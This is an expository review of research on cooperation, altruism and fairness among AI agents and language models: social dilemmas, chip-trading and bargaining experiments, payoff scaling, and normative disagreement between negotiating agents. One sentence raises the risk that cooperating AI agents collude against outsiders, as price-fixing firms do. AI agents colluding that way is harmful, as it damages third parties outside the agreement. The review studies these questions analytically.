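The argument for building institutions is that they don't depend on anyone's goodwill. Tewolde and colleagues point out that prompting or training models to be considerate works only if every user or developer chooses to do it. Anyone who doesn't can exploit those who do, and competition then favours the exploiters, as it did in the simulated population without contracts. A contract works even when nobody knows the agents' motives, and it keeps working as they get better at pursuing their own interests.

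The case for training dispositions starts with what contracts can't cover. A contract works only if the parties foresee the act, someone notices when a player breaks the agreement, and the fine is worth something to the player who receives it. No contract would require an employee to forward a document that nobody else knows she has. The players also have to bargain over the terms, and a selfish agent will try to get the larger share.

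The two approaches can support each other, because even a modest concern for the other player allows a contract to work with much weaker enforcement. Suppose a contract with a fine of 3 catches a defector only some of the time. A selfish agent saves 2 by defecting, so it will cooperate only if the chance of being caught is at least two-thirds. An agent with a weight of 0.2 on its partner's payoff will cooperate if the chance is about 42 per cent.

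Both approaches also carry the risk that agents will cooperate with one another at the expense of people outside the agreement, as companies do when they fix prices.

### Tests of altruism in language models

Developers who want to train dispositions need tests of whether a model will accept a lower payoff. In *The Emergence of Altruism in Large-Language-Model Agents Society*, Li, Jia and Zhao (2025) distinguish "costless altruism", which benefits the group without changing the agent's own payoff, from "altruistic sacrifice", which lowers it. They placed 225 agents in a simulated city with nine blocks. A block is best for its residents when it is half full, and slightly over half full is better than slightly under. The agents could move and were told to consider both their own payoff and the total.

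| Model | Moves that were either costless altruism or sacrifice |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 51.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 31.2% |
| o1-mini | 0.3% |
| o3-mini | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0% |

The published results combine the two categories, so we can't tell from them how often a model accepted a loss. Some of the percentages may also be based on very few moves. All of Gemini 2.5 Pro's figures in this condition are multiples of a thirteenth, which suggests its agents may have moved only 13 times before the city settled.

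Even the sacrifices could require very little concern for others. Suppose an agent leaves a block with 30 residents for one with 20. Its own payoff falls from 0.90 to 0.84, while the other residents of the two blocks gain a total of 1.38, so the agent gives up only about 0.04 for each unit the others gain. The classification also uses the agent's present payoff as the baseline, so it doesn't count the payoff an agent forgoes when it stays where it is and turns down a better block to spare that block's residents.

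A simpler test is to let a model divide money. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from 2024, 100 units to share with an anonymous recipient. They changed one word in the prompt to make the model's persona generous or selfish. The generous persona gave away 49.1 per cent on average, and the selfish one gave away 22.1 per cent. With no persona, the model gave away 46.4 per cent, compared with about 28 per cent for people in earlier experiments.

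An agent loses one unit for every unit it gives away, so by the weight formula only an agent that valued the recipient's payoff as highly as its own would give anything. The selfish persona still gave more than a fifth. The model may have been imitating how people divide money, and in any case it had no use for the units it kept.

Zhang and colleagues then looked for patterns in the model's internal activity that differed between the generous and selfish prompts. When they pushed this activity in the generous direction during a trust game, with no persona in the prompt, the average investment rose from 16.4 to 43.2 per cent. Pushing it in the selfish direction reduced the average to 2.8 per cent. The same changes shifted behaviour in other games about sharing, but had almost no effect on three puzzles with numerical answers. This is some evidence that a disposition can carry over from one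 situation to another, at least in this model.

### The same game with different numbers

Multiplying every payoff in a game by the same positive number leaves *c*/*b* unchanged, so neither patience nor a fixed weight on the partner's payoff gives an agent a reason to change its behaviour.

Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, had each of five models play a ten-round prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself. The prompt described a criminal interrogation and stated the payoffs as penalties, which the researchers multiplied by ten different numbers from 0.01 to 1,000. Each model played 2,000 games across five languages.

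| Model | Lowest cooperation rate at any scale | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 27.4% | 91.0% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 43.8% | 68.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.2% | 87.2% |
| Qwen3 235B | 39.9% | 49.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37.1% | 45.2% |

Each model's ten cooperation rates varied more than chance can plausibly explain. Grok 4.20 was the least cooperative of the five models at one payoff scale and the most cooperative at another, so a researcher who used only one set of payoffs could have reached either conclusion. Some models cooperated more as the payoffs grew and others cooperated less, so an average across models hides much of the effect.

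The researchers also told each agent that it was either cooperative or selfish. At the two smallest scales, all five models cooperated more when told they were selfish. Qwen3 235B did so at every scale, by 91 percentage points at the two smallest and 68 at the others.

Han and colleagues don't establish why, but one possible explanation is that some models read the penalties as rewards. If the numbers were rewards, the cooperative option would always earn a player more, so a selfish agent would choose it. The Arabic and Chinese prompts made this mistake easier by stating penalties while asking the agent to maximise its reward. A model that misread the game this way would appear to accept a larger penalty to help the other player when it was trying to benefit itself.

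The young children in Blake and Rand's study also gave away a smaller share of their stickers when they valued the stickers more. But the children were giving up something they wanted more, while only the numbers changed in this experiment. A cooperation rate from one set of payoffs is therefore weak evidence about a model's general willingness to help, and researchers inferring a weight should check that it stays the same when the units change.

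### Whether stronger reasoning lowers cooperation

Several experiments suggest that models trained to reason at length before answering are less cooperative. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) used a public goods game in which players could enforce norms. Traditional models cooperated about as well as people do, while reasoning models often failed to sustain cooperation. *The Memory Curse* (2026) notes that Li and Shirado (2025) also found less cooperation among reasoning models. Reasoning probably reduces cooperation because working through the payoffs reveals that defecting earns an agent more in each round.

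Later results make the pattern look less general. In the single-round games that Tewolde and colleagues ran, the models that didn't reason at length defected as consistently as those that did. This is evidence that a model can defect without lengthy reasoning. It can't show whether such reasoning lowers cooperation, because the models that didn't use it already cooperated almost never.

Affonso's comparison avoids this problem, since cooperation rates in the prisoner's dilemma ranged from 1.5 to 71.5 per cent. A model's developer explained more of the variation than its size, generation or reasoning capability. OpenAI's small models became less cooperative over time, falling from 50.3 per cent for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano, while Google's Flash models became more cooperative, rising from 8.3 to 56.8 per cent. Anthropic's larger models cooperated about 70 per cent of the time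 and its smaller ones about 40 per cent. In the most direct comparison of reasoning capability, the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5 per cent of the time and the "Thinking" version 26.5 per cent.

Reasoning models were also at both extremes in the simulated city. o1-mini and o3-mini almost never made an altruistic move, while about half of the moves by DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were altruistic. Training a model to reason may affect cooperation differently depending on what else the developer rewards.

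Reasoning can also increase cooperation when an agent has a good reason to cooperate. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, more reasoning effort brought the models' choices closer to those predicted by a theory in which a selfish player cooperates if the other player is similar enough. Games with mediators similarly test whether a model can recognise its own interest. GPT-4o, the most cooperative model without any arrangement, earned only 24 per cent of the possible gain when mediators were available, because it often failed to delegate. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and both versions of Gemini 3 Flash, which refused to cooperate in a single round, earned 85 to 87 per cent once mediators made cooperation in their own interest.

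## People and language models trading chips with hidden values

In most bargaining, the other side can refuse an offer, unlike in experiments where people give money to a partner who has no say. A proposer who asks for too much may end up with nothing, so offering more can benefit both players.

### The offer a selfish proposer would make

Suppose a trade would create 10 units, and one party proposes how to divide them. If her partner refuses, both get 0.

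| Offer to the partner | Chance that the partner accepts | Proposer's average gain | Partner's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.3 | 2.4 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 0.7 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 6 | 0.8 | 3.2 | 4.8 |

Raising the offer from 2 to 5 earns the proposer 1.1 more on average, even though she offers 3 more units. Only the step from 5 to 6 lowers her average payoff. She loses 0.3 and her partner gains 1.3, so she gives up about 0.23 for each unit her partner gains. She would take this step knowingly only if she valued her partner's payoff at least about 23% as much as her own.

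An offer should therefore be judged against what a self-interested proposer would offer in the same position. Here a selfish proposer would choose an even split, so choosing one isn't good evidence of generosity, even though it is more generous than keeping all 10 units. An offer of 2 isn't good evidence of selfishness either, because it leaves both sides worse off than an offer of 5. The proposer has probably misjudged her partner.

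Her position includes her beliefs. If she thinks a partner would accept 5 only half the time, she expects 2.5 from that offer and 3.2 from an offer of 6, so she will offer 6 even if she cares nothing about her partner. When the units are money, a dislike of risk can also lead her to make the higher offer, since it is more likely to leave her with something.

### Trading chips for money

In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared how people, language models and purpose-built programs trade chips. Three players each start with ten chips of every colour, in games with two, three or four colours. A green chip is worth $0.50 to everyone. For each other colour, every player has a private value drawn at random between $0.10 and $1.00. Players know this range but not one another's values.

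The three players take turns proposing to swap some chips of one colour for some of another, until each has proposed three times. The other two privately accept or decline, and if both accept, one of them is randomly chosen to make the trade. Everyone can see the chips each player holds and all past proposals. A player's payout is the increase in the value of her chips.

When an experimenter assigns values in this way, economists call them induced values. Researchers can use them to calculate how much each player would gain or lose from any trade, but have to infer from behaviour how much a player cares about the others.

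The 216 human participants, all in the United States, each played two games and were paid $4 plus their gains from one of the games. The researchers then replayed the same starting positions with GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro (May 2024 versions) and with what they call Bayesian agents. All players in a game were of the same kind. A Bayesian agent proposes the trade with the highest average gain for itself, given its beliefs about the other players' values. It assumes that other players accept any trade that benefits them, and after each decision it rules out the values that are inconsistent with that decision.

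The table gives results for the game with three colours. The maximum is the largest total gain that leaves no player worse off than at the start.

| Players | Total gain, as share of maximum | Proposer's gain when accepted | Proposer's gain had a rejected offer succeeded | Chips offered per chip requested, accepted trades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 59% | $1.21 | $1.83 | 1.04 |
| GPT-4o | 62% | $0.44 | $0.35 | 1.77 |
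| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 42% | $0.33 | $0.53 | 1.39 |
| Bayesian agents | 80% | $3.17 | $3.39 | 0.94 |

GPT-4o's groups gained about as much in total as the human groups did, and the small difference could easily be due to chance. But GPT-4o's proposers gained only about a third as much from each accepted trade as human proposers did, so either their partners gained more per trade or the groups traded more often.

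Qian and colleagues conclude that the language models were "concessionary", offering many chips in return for few, while people's offers followed a norm of fairness. They suggest that the models' style may come from training on cooperative conversations, general caution, or an aversion to unequal outcomes. They warn that tougher opponents could exploit it.

### Whether the models were generous

The number of chips each player trades is a poor guide to how much value they give up. Suppose green chips are worth $0.50 each to both players, while blue chips are worth $0.20 each to one and $0.40 each to the other. If the first player gives five blue chips for three green ones, both players gain $0.50. Each gives up chips that are worth less to them than the chips they receive, as when two companies trade across regions.

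We can work out a self-interested baseline for the simplest version of the game, in which the only colours are green and blue. Suppose the first proposer values blue chips at $0.20, and the other players accept any trade that benefits them. If she considers only this turn, her options include:

| Offer | Proposer's gain if accepted | Chance that someone accepts | Proposer's average gain | Partner's average gain |
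|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 blue for 10 green | $3.40 | 66% | $2.24 | $0.99 |
| 10 blue for 10 green | $3.00 | 80% | $2.41 | $2.01 |
| 10 blue for 5 green | $0.50 | 97% | $0.49 | $3.65 |

The one-for-one swap is the best first offer she can make for herself, so a purely selfish player would propose it, though an observer might attribute it to a norm of fairness. If she valued blue chips at $0.40, she would do better to offer only 8 of them for 10 green. Whether an even swap is selfish or a concession therefore depends on how much the player values each color.

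If a player offered ten blue chips for five green instead of swapping one for one, she would lose $1.92 on average and her partner would gain $1.64, so she would prefer the one-for-one swap even if she valued her partner's gain as highly as her own. At the lower price, players who value blue chips less also accept, and one of them may get the chips by chance instead of someone who values them more.

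By this standard, GPT-4o's offers were poor for the proposer. In the two-colour game, its accepted trades earned the proposer $0.15 on average, compared with $2.25 for the Bayesian agents. The two kinds of agent faced different partners and traded from different holdings as the game went on, so the difference is only a rough measure of sacrifice. But it is large, and GPT-4o could probably have found offers that earned it more.

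An offer that is poor for the proposer is costly help only if it benefits the partner, and several results suggest that many of these offers were mistakes. GPT-4o's rejected offers in the three-colour game would have earned it only $0.35. A proposer who asks for very little and is still refused has probably misjudged what the others want, or offered a trade too small to interest them.

The models also broke their instructions. Their prompt included instructions to make as much money as possible and never to propose a trade that loses money, but in the two-colour game Gemini 1.5 Pro lost an average of $0.31 from its accepted proposals. Arithmetic errors may partly explain this, because the standard prompt left the models to calculate what their chips would be worth after a proposed trade, while the human participants' screen showed this automatically. The prompt did include the model's gain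 or loss when it had to respond to an offer.

Groups of Bayesian agents also gained more in total than groups of GPT-4o agents. A player's average gain, a third of the group's, was about 27 per cent of the maximum in the Bayesian groups and 21 per cent in the GPT-4o groups. Because every player both proposes and responds, a GPT-4o agent that gave up a lot as proposer got some of it back when the others proposed, but all of them would have done better by trading as the Bayesian agents did. The Bayesian agents' self-interested proposals created more for everyone because an agent seeking the largest gain looks for partners whose values differ most from its own.

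Two smaller models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini, offered to swap exactly one chip for one other about 90 per cent of the time. These trades look fair and rarely leave the proposer worse off, but they miss most of the possible gains. A game has only nine turns, so a small trade can use up a turn in which both sides could have gained more.

The evidence about people is harder to interpret. Rejected human offers would have earned the proposer $1.83, compared with $1.21 for accepted ones, as we would expect if greedier offers were more likely to fail. People also sometimes refuse profitable trades they consider unfair, which a Bayesian agent never does. The selfish offer to a person may therefore be closer to an even split than the selfish offer to a Bayesian agent. Qian and colleagues recognise that participants may have made fair offers because they expected others to reject unfair ones.

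To test this, the researchers could use the human decisions to estimate how the chance of acceptance rises with the offer, then calculate which offer would have earned each proposer the most. Only the gap between that maximum and the proposer's earnings would count as a sacrifice, and some of that gap would still be due to error.

### AI advisers, coaches and delegates

A proposer that looks after only its own side can still benefit others. In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) gave 243 people access to an AI assistant based on Gemini 2.5 Flash in the same kind of game. Each group of three played once with each of three forms of assistance, in random order: an adviser that recommended a move, a coach that commented on the player's own draft, and a delegate that made the move without letting the player change it. Players chose on every turn whether to use the assistant,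 and the others couldn't tell whether they had.

In the earlier experiment, players in groups without AI achieved 53.7 per cent of the maximum total gain. Players with access to a delegate achieved 8.4 percentage points more, compared with 2.6 more for the coach and 0.6 more for the adviser. None of these differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Participants nonetheless preferred the adviser, which 44 per cent would choose for another game, compared with 19 per cent for the delegate.

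When people used the adviser, they changed 29.4 per cent of its proposals, and about half of these changes made the trade smaller. If both sides would have gained from a trade, halving it halves each side's gain.

People who had access to a delegate but never used it to make a proposal averaged 21.8 per cent of the group's maximum, about a fifth more than the 17.9 per cent averaged by players in the earlier groups. They also did slightly better than those who used the delegate, who averaged 20.1 per cent. Zhu and colleagues describe the delegates as cooperative "market-makers" whose better proposals benefited everyone.

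That may be right, but the evidence is weak. The non-users' advantage over the earlier groups was not significant after correction (*p* = 0.16). Participants also chose whether to use the delegate, so stronger bargainers may have preferred to play on their own. Zhu and colleagues think this self-selection explains at least part of the result. In games with an adviser, players accepted about as many AI-assisted proposals of similar quality as in games with a delegate, yet non-users did no better than the earlier groups.

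Even if the delegates did help non-users, this wouldn't be evidence of generosity, because they were instructed to get as much as possible for their own user by making proposals that others were likely to accept. When such a proposal succeeds, both sides gain, which counts as free help. The users' slightly lower average doesn't make the help a sacrifice, because a sacrifice would mean earning less than the same users would have earned without the delegate. People with access to a delegate earned a little more than players in the earlier groups, although this difference wasn't significant either.

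### Why some worthwhile trades fail

None of these groups came close to the maximum. Some of the shortfall comes from mistakes and the limited number of turns, but hidden values would cause a problem even for perfect bargainers.

Suppose a seller has a machine that is worth either 0 or 8 to her, and a buyer values it at either 2 or 10. Each knows only their own value and considers the other's two possible values equally likely. The gains from trade are:

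| | Worth 2 to the buyer | Worth 10 to the buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Worth 0 to the seller | 2 | 10 |
| Worth 8 to the seller | No worthwhile trade | 2 |

If every worthwhile trade took place, the average gain would be (2 + 10 + 0 + 2)/4 = 3.5.

Suppose the buyer and seller each name one of their two possible values and trade at the midpoint, unless the seller's figure is higher. A buyer who values the machine at 10 and says so pays 5 or 9, depending on the seller's figure, and gains 3 on average. If he claims it is worth only 2 to him, he exaggerates how much a higher price would hurt him. He can then buy only when the seller names 0, but he pays 1 and gains 9, so his average gain against an honest seller rises to 4.5.

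The seller has the same reason to exaggerate. When the machine is worth 0 to her and 10 to him, she can claim it is worth 8 to her. But if both exaggerate, they lose a trade worth 10. In equilibrium under this rule, a low-value seller and a high-value buyer each exaggerate 60 per cent of the time. The trade worth 10 then fails 36 per cent of the time, and the average gain falls from 3.5 to 2.

A cleverer rule can't solve the problem completely. Under any rule where every worthwhile trade takes place and neither side expects to lose by taking part, a buyer who values the machine at 10 can behave like one who values it at 2. He will then get the machine half the time, at an average price of no more than 2, so he gains at least 4 on average. The rule therefore has to give him at least 4 on average to make honesty worthwhile. By the same argument, it has to give at least 4 on average to a seller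 who values the machine at 0.

The buyer and the seller are each in this position half the time, so the rule has to give each of them an average of 2, or 4 in total. The trades create only 3.5, so somebody outside the bargain would have to supply the missing 0.5.

Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved the general result in 1983 for a buyer and a seller whose private values can fall anywhere in two overlapping ranges, so that neither can be sure a worthwhile trade exists. No procedure can guarantee every worthwhile trade if taking part is voluntary, each side does best by being honest, and no outsider adds money. The result depends on the uncertainty about whether to trade at all. If the machine were worth 0 or 4 to the seller and 6 or 10 to the buyer, they could always trade at a price of 5, and neither would gain by exaggerating.

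Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, cite the theorem as context for their finding that even the strongest language models leave some gains unrealised. They ran 15,000 negotiations among five leading models, each of which played both buyer and seller. Each side had a private limit on the price it could accept. The most successful model, with the largest share of the gains and the highest rate of agreement, opened with demands far above cost and then conceded enough to close the deal. A cautious model that conceded quickly did worst on both measures as a buyer.

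Conceding quickly therefore doesn't always make agreement more likely, though a higher final offer usually should. The most successful model's concessions also weren't necessarily sacrifices, since its opening demands may have been higher than any buyer would accept.

### What an offer leaves unknown

Suppose a buyer raises his offer for a machine from 2 to 5 and complains that he can hardly afford it. At that price, he gains 1 if the machine is worth 6 to him and 5 if it is worth 10. He has a reason to make the same complaint in both cases. Even an observer who knew how much he valued the machine would need to know what he thought the seller would accept.

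*The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026) gives an example of the second problem. More than 2,000 people bargained in groups of three over how to divide 12 points, with some players labelled as AI although all were human. When players labelled as human faced one opponent with each label, their first proposals gave an average of 3.33 points to the opponent labelled human and 2.39 to the one labelled AI. The researchers say their design can't show how much of this difference comes from expecting an AI to bargain differently and how much from believing it deserves less.

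In the invented example with 10 units, a change in expectations would be enough to lower a proposer's offer. If she believes that an AI will accept an offer of 2 with probability 0.7 instead of 0.3, her average gain from that offer rises from 2.4 to 5.6. An offer of 5 earns her at most 5, so she will cut her offer to 2 even if she cares as little about human partners as about AI ones.

One alternative is to evaluate a bargainer's whole strategy against a range of opponents. Smithline, Mascioli and colleagues, in *Measuring Competition and Cooperation in LLM Bargaining*, did this with nine versions of language models dividing items that each side valued differently. One of their measures was regret, which in this kind of analysis is how much more an agent could have earned by using another strategy. GPT-4o and o3-mini best balanced total gains with fairness and were the hardest to exploit,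 while a rigidly tough strategy exposed weaknesses in the Gemini and Claude models. The concessions GPT-4o made in the chip game therefore don't show that it is easy to exploit in other negotiations. Regret alone doesn't show whether an agent earned less because it was generous or because it played poorly.

An experimenter could separate them by controlling the proposer's beliefs as well as the payoffs. For example, a computer could accept or reject offers with probabilities that the proposer knows, while a real person receives the partner's share. With the probabilities in the first table, a proposer who chose 6 over 5 would know that she was giving up 0.3 on average so that somebody else could gain 1.3. As with the children's cards, repeating the choice with the options rearranged would help rule out mistakes.

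## Learning agents with different standards of fairness

Even when two agents know each other's payoffs exactly and both want an agreement, they can fail to reach one if they disagree about which agreement is fair. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) call this normative disagreement in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*. In one of their examples, two companies each train an AI system to negotiate for them, without consulting each other about what the systems should treat as fair. Both systems may follow defensible standards that favor different outcomes. At least one system then has to accept an outcome that is worse by its own standard, or there is no deal.

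### Games with one fair answer and games with several

In a game called Bach or Stravinsky, two people want to go to a concert together, but each has to choose a composer without knowing the other's choice. Stastny and colleagues compare three versions:

| Version | Both choose Bach | Both choose Stravinsky | Different choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure coordination | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| Symmetric bargaining | (3, 2) | (2, 3) | (0, 0) |
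| Asymmetric bargaining | (4, 1) | (2, 2) | (0, 0) |

In pure coordination, the players may fail to match, but they have nothing to disagree about. The other two versions are bargaining problems because the players disagree about which of the two efficient outcomes is better.

The symmetric version still has an obvious solution, which is for the players to toss a coin that both can see. Each then gets 2.5 on average. Every impartial standard, meaning one that ignores which player is which, selects this solution.

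In the asymmetric version, different impartial standards lead to different choices. Bach gives the higher total payoff (5 instead of 4), but Stravinsky gives the higher minimum payoff (2 instead of 1). A coin toss between them gives average payoffs of (3, 1.5), which is both the Nash and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution.

Impartiality rules out some demands. Suppose the efficient outcomes are (15, 10) and (1, 11). The second player prefers (1, 11), but no impartial standard ranks it above (15, 10). An impartial standard must rank (1, 11) equal to (11, 1), and both players do better at (15, 10) than at (11, 1).

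The first two standards also need a common unit for the players' payoffs. If we multiply the second player's payoffs by 3, the outcomes become (4, 3) and (2, 6). Now Stravinsky has the higher total and Bach gives the worse-off player more, so each standard selects the outcome the other selected before, although neither player's preferences have changed.

The repeated prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, has one outcome that nearly everyone would call cooperative. An agent that learns to cooperate there has learned not to exploit its partner, but it hasn't had to choose between different ideas of a fair deal.

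### Training agents apart

Stastny and colleagues used four repeated games. Two of them, the prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game, are social dilemmas with one obvious way to cooperate. In the Coin Game, two players on a grid each get 1 point for every coin they pick up and lose 2 whenever the other takes a coin of their colour.

The other two, an asymmetric version of Bach or Stravinsky and a new coin game, are asymmetric bargaining problems. In the coin game, the players can collect a "Cooperation coin" only by moving onto it together, and only the player of the same colour can collect a "Disagreement coin". Their total payoff is highest if they always go for Cooperation coins, but this favours one player. Under a standard that also penalises inequality, the other player can sometimes take a Disagreement coin.

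The agents learned by one of two methods. The first is a form of tit-for-tat, in which an agent learns one policy for cooperating and another for punishing. The cooperative policy maximises a standard that the designer chooses, either the total payoff or the total minus a penalty for inequality. If the agent detects that its partner has departed from the cooperative policy, it switches to the punishing policy, which minimises the partner's payoff. The second method, Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA), has no explicit standard. A LOLA agent takes account of how its behaviour will change what its partner learns.

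After the agents were trained, the researchers paired each one either with its training partner or with an agent from a separate run. A score of 0 meant cooperation had failed, and 1 meant the outcome was the best possible by at least one of the standards.

In the two social dilemmas, agents from separate runs typically cooperated. In the bargaining problems, agents from separate runs with matching standards did slightly worse than agents that had trained together, and those with clashing standards did much worse. In Bach or Stravinsky, separate LOLA runs settled on different efficient outcomes even though nobody had given the agents different standards, so independent training can create a clash by itself.

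The table gives the scores of the tit-for-tat agents in the new coin game:

| First player's standard | Second player: total payoff | Second player: less inequality | Second player: accepts either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total payoff | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Less inequality | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Accepts either | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

When the agents held different standards of fairness, cooperation broke down under one assignment of standards to players (0.12) but was unharmed when the standards were swapped (0.92). This is probably because each agent in the first case held the standard that favoured itself. The player who gained most from Cooperation coins treated the other's Disagreement coins as defection and punished them. In the second case, each agent held the standard that favoured its partner, so neither did anything the other would punish.

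Generosity on both sides can hurt both players. In the asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky game, suppose the first player wants to help whoever does worse and the second wants the highest total. The first chooses Stravinsky, the second chooses Bach, and both get nothing because each has given way to the other.

The results depend partly on which runs the researchers kept. They discarded Bach or Stravinsky runs in which agents were trained to reach the highest total payoff but learned the more equal outcome. In the new coin game, LOLA produced mostly egalitarian agents, and the researchers labelled those slightly closer to the highest total "utilitarian". Pairing agents with different labels caused little extra failure. The tit-for-tat agents provide better evidence about the effect of conflicting standards, because the researchers chose those agents' standards directly.

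### Agents that can change their standard

The tit-for-tat agents handled clashes badly for two reasons. In Bach or Stravinsky, they had no way to respond to a mismatch, so it continued. In the new coin game, they mistook some play that was fair by another standard for defection.

Stastny and colleagues therefore gave each agent a set of acceptable standards. Each agent starts with one of them. If its partner seems to be following a different standard, the agent picks again at random from its own set. It punishes only after checking that a difference in standards doesn't explain its partner's behavior.

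In Bach or Stravinsky, agents then failed to coordinate only when their sets had no standard in common. In the new coin game, the worst score rose from 0.12 to 0.69 when the second player accepted either standard, and to 0.91 when the first player did.

Flexibility seems to have lowered scores slightly when the agents already shared a standard. Two agents that maximised the total scored 0.82 together, but only 0.69 if the second also accepted the other standard. The agents may have lost time by changing standards unnecessarily, though chance could also explain differences of this size.

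### What flexibility costs

Suppose two delivery firms, A and B, want to share a depot. The east site is worth 9 to A and 3 to B, the west site is worth 5 to each, and having no depot is worth 0. Each firm sends an agent to negotiate. A's agent favours the highest total, which means the east site, and B's favours the best result for whoever does worse, which means the west site. Each firm can also tell its agent to accept either standard. If both agents are flexible, they toss a coin.

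| | B's agent insists on west | B's agent is flexible |
|---|---|---|
| A's agent insists on east | (0, 0) | (9, 3) |
| A's agent is flexible | (5, 5) | (7, 4) |

A flexible agent always gets a deal, but its partner can take advantage of this. If A's agent is flexible, B gets 5 by insisting and 4 by being flexible too. If B's agent is flexible, A gets 9 by insisting and 7 by being flexible too. Each firm therefore wants to insist if it expects the other to give way, and to give way if it expects the other to insist. The firms still have to bargain, but now over which standards to accept instead of over sites.

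A should send a flexible agent if the chance that B's agent insists is above 2/7, or about 29 per cent. For B, the threshold is 25 per cent. A can therefore remove B's reason to insist only by sending an agent that insists at least a quarter of the time. Whenever A's agent insists and B's agent insists on the west site, both firms get nothing.

Stastny and colleagues call this a trade-off between exploitability and robustness, and argue that better communication can't remove it. If an agent will reach an efficient agreement with a partner whatever standard of fairness the partner holds, the partner has a reason to insist on the standard it likes best.

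Flexibility can also vary in degree. Suppose the firms choose a site every month, begin with different choices, and keep a site once they agree on it. If B insists on the west site and A's agent picks at random after each mismatch, they lose two months on average. If A's agent picks the east site 80 per cent of the time, they lose five. But if B's agent picks at random, A's bias causes no extra delay, and once the firms agree, A averages 8.2 a month instead of the 7 it would average if its own agent picked at random.

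Whether giving way is costly help depends on what the other side would have done. If B's agent would never accept the east site, A's only alternative to the west site is no depot, so A gains 5 by agreeing and its help to B is free. If B's agent was about to accept the east site, A gives up 4 by agreeing to the west site so that B can gain 2. When A is unsure, giving way is costly on average only if the chance that B would have accepted the east site is above 5/9.

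### Mirroring the partner's cooperation

*Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (Baumann, 2022), a master's thesis at University College London, proposes that an agent give up more when its partner seems more cooperative. The agent maximises its own payoff plus α times its partner's, where α runs from 0 (pure self-interest) to 1 (full cooperation). It estimates its partner's α and sets its own to match, or slightly higher to be forgiving.

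Two agents that copy each other's weights exactly keep the weights they start with. If both start at 0.2, they will never make a sacrifice of 0.3 that gives the partner 1. If each instead adds 0.1 to its estimate of the other's weight and they take turns adjusting, both reach full cooperation after nine adjustments. But this margin has to be larger than the usual error in the estimates. If each agent underestimates the other's weight by 0.15 and adds only 0.1, their weights fall by 0.05 at every turn.

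Baumann suggests estimating the partner's weight either from its actions or from the agent's own rewards. The second method is easy to apply, but its results are hard to interpret, since low rewards can also come from bad luck or from a clash of standards. The thesis reports no experiments with the proposal.

The method assumes that the agents already agree on what counts as fair. If the standard is total payoff, B should accept the east site when B's weight is at least 0.5, because B gives up 2 and A gains 4. A would need a weight of 2 to accept the west site in return, which is above the maximum, so only B makes a sacrifice. If B follows the egalitarian standard and refuses, A will conclude that B's weight is below 0.5 and reduce its own. A may then refuse B other favours, even though B was willing to make sacrifices under the egalitarian standard.

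Baumann recognises elsewhere in the thesis that an outcome that one agent considers fair may look like exploitation to another. He recommends that agents aim for partial cooperation in such cases and keep punishments proportionate, so that one dispute doesn't permanently end cooperation.

### Minimising the partner's regret

In *Social Cooperation in Conversational AI Agents*, Çelikok, Bandyopadhyay and Loftin (2025) propose judging an AI assistant by how its partner fares. They use altruistic regret, which they had defined in *On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate* (Loftin, Bandyopadhyay and Çelikok, 2024). Altruistic regret is the payoff the partner would have received in the efficient equilibrium that is worst for the partner, minus the payoff the partner actually received.

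The east site is the worse of the two efficient outcomes for B, which gets 3 there. A's altruistic regret is therefore 3 with no depot, 0 at the east site and −2 at the west site.

How much A must give up depends on how it uses the measure. If A only has to keep its regret at or below zero, it can hold out for the east site as long as B eventually accepts. If A has to make its regret as low as possible, it must choose the west site and give up 4 so that B gains 2. The starting point is fixed, so A can lower its regret only by raising B's payoff, no matter how much A loses.

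A single-round prisoner's dilemma shows the same gap. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium, so an agent can reach zero regret without ever cooperating. To minimise its regret, it would have to cooperate even with a partner that always defects.

Çelikok and colleagues set minimisation as the goal, but they prove that an agent can keep its expected regret close to zero. They expect that outcomes with low regret for the partner will usually have low regret for the AI too. That is plausible when an assistant and its user want nearly the same thing, but less so when two firms want different sites.

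Loftin and colleagues' agent first watches members of a population interact. When it meets a partner, it imitates a member of that population long enough to reach a good joint outcome. It then commits to a strategy that leaves the partner about as well off as before, provided the partner plays its best response. They call this last step "coercive".

The proof assumes that partners adapt well enough to do nearly as well, on average, as they would have by always taking the best single action. It also assumes that any two members of the population can reach a nearly efficient outcome together. The clashing agents in the 2021 experiments don't meet the second assumption, so the guarantee doesn't apply to a population of them.

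### Language models and rival standards

The 2021 agents were small programs, and their designers could choose the agents' standards. Language models pick up standards in training, and models from different developers can have different ones. In *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)*, Deck, Allmendinger and colleagues (2026) had groups of language-model agents choose a principle for distributing income before they knew their own place in the distribution. In the main experiment, 29 of 33 groups chose the highest average income with a guaranteed minimum, compared with 23 of 34 groups of people in the original study.

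Both the choice of model and the language affected the results. Fourteen of the 33 groups that used Chinese models preferred to make the lowest income as high as possible, compared with 4 of the 33 that used American models. Fifteen of the 34 Spanish-speaking groups failed to agree, compared with 4 of the 34 English-speaking groups. Two companies could therefore end up with clashing agents just by buying different models or writing their prompts in different languages.

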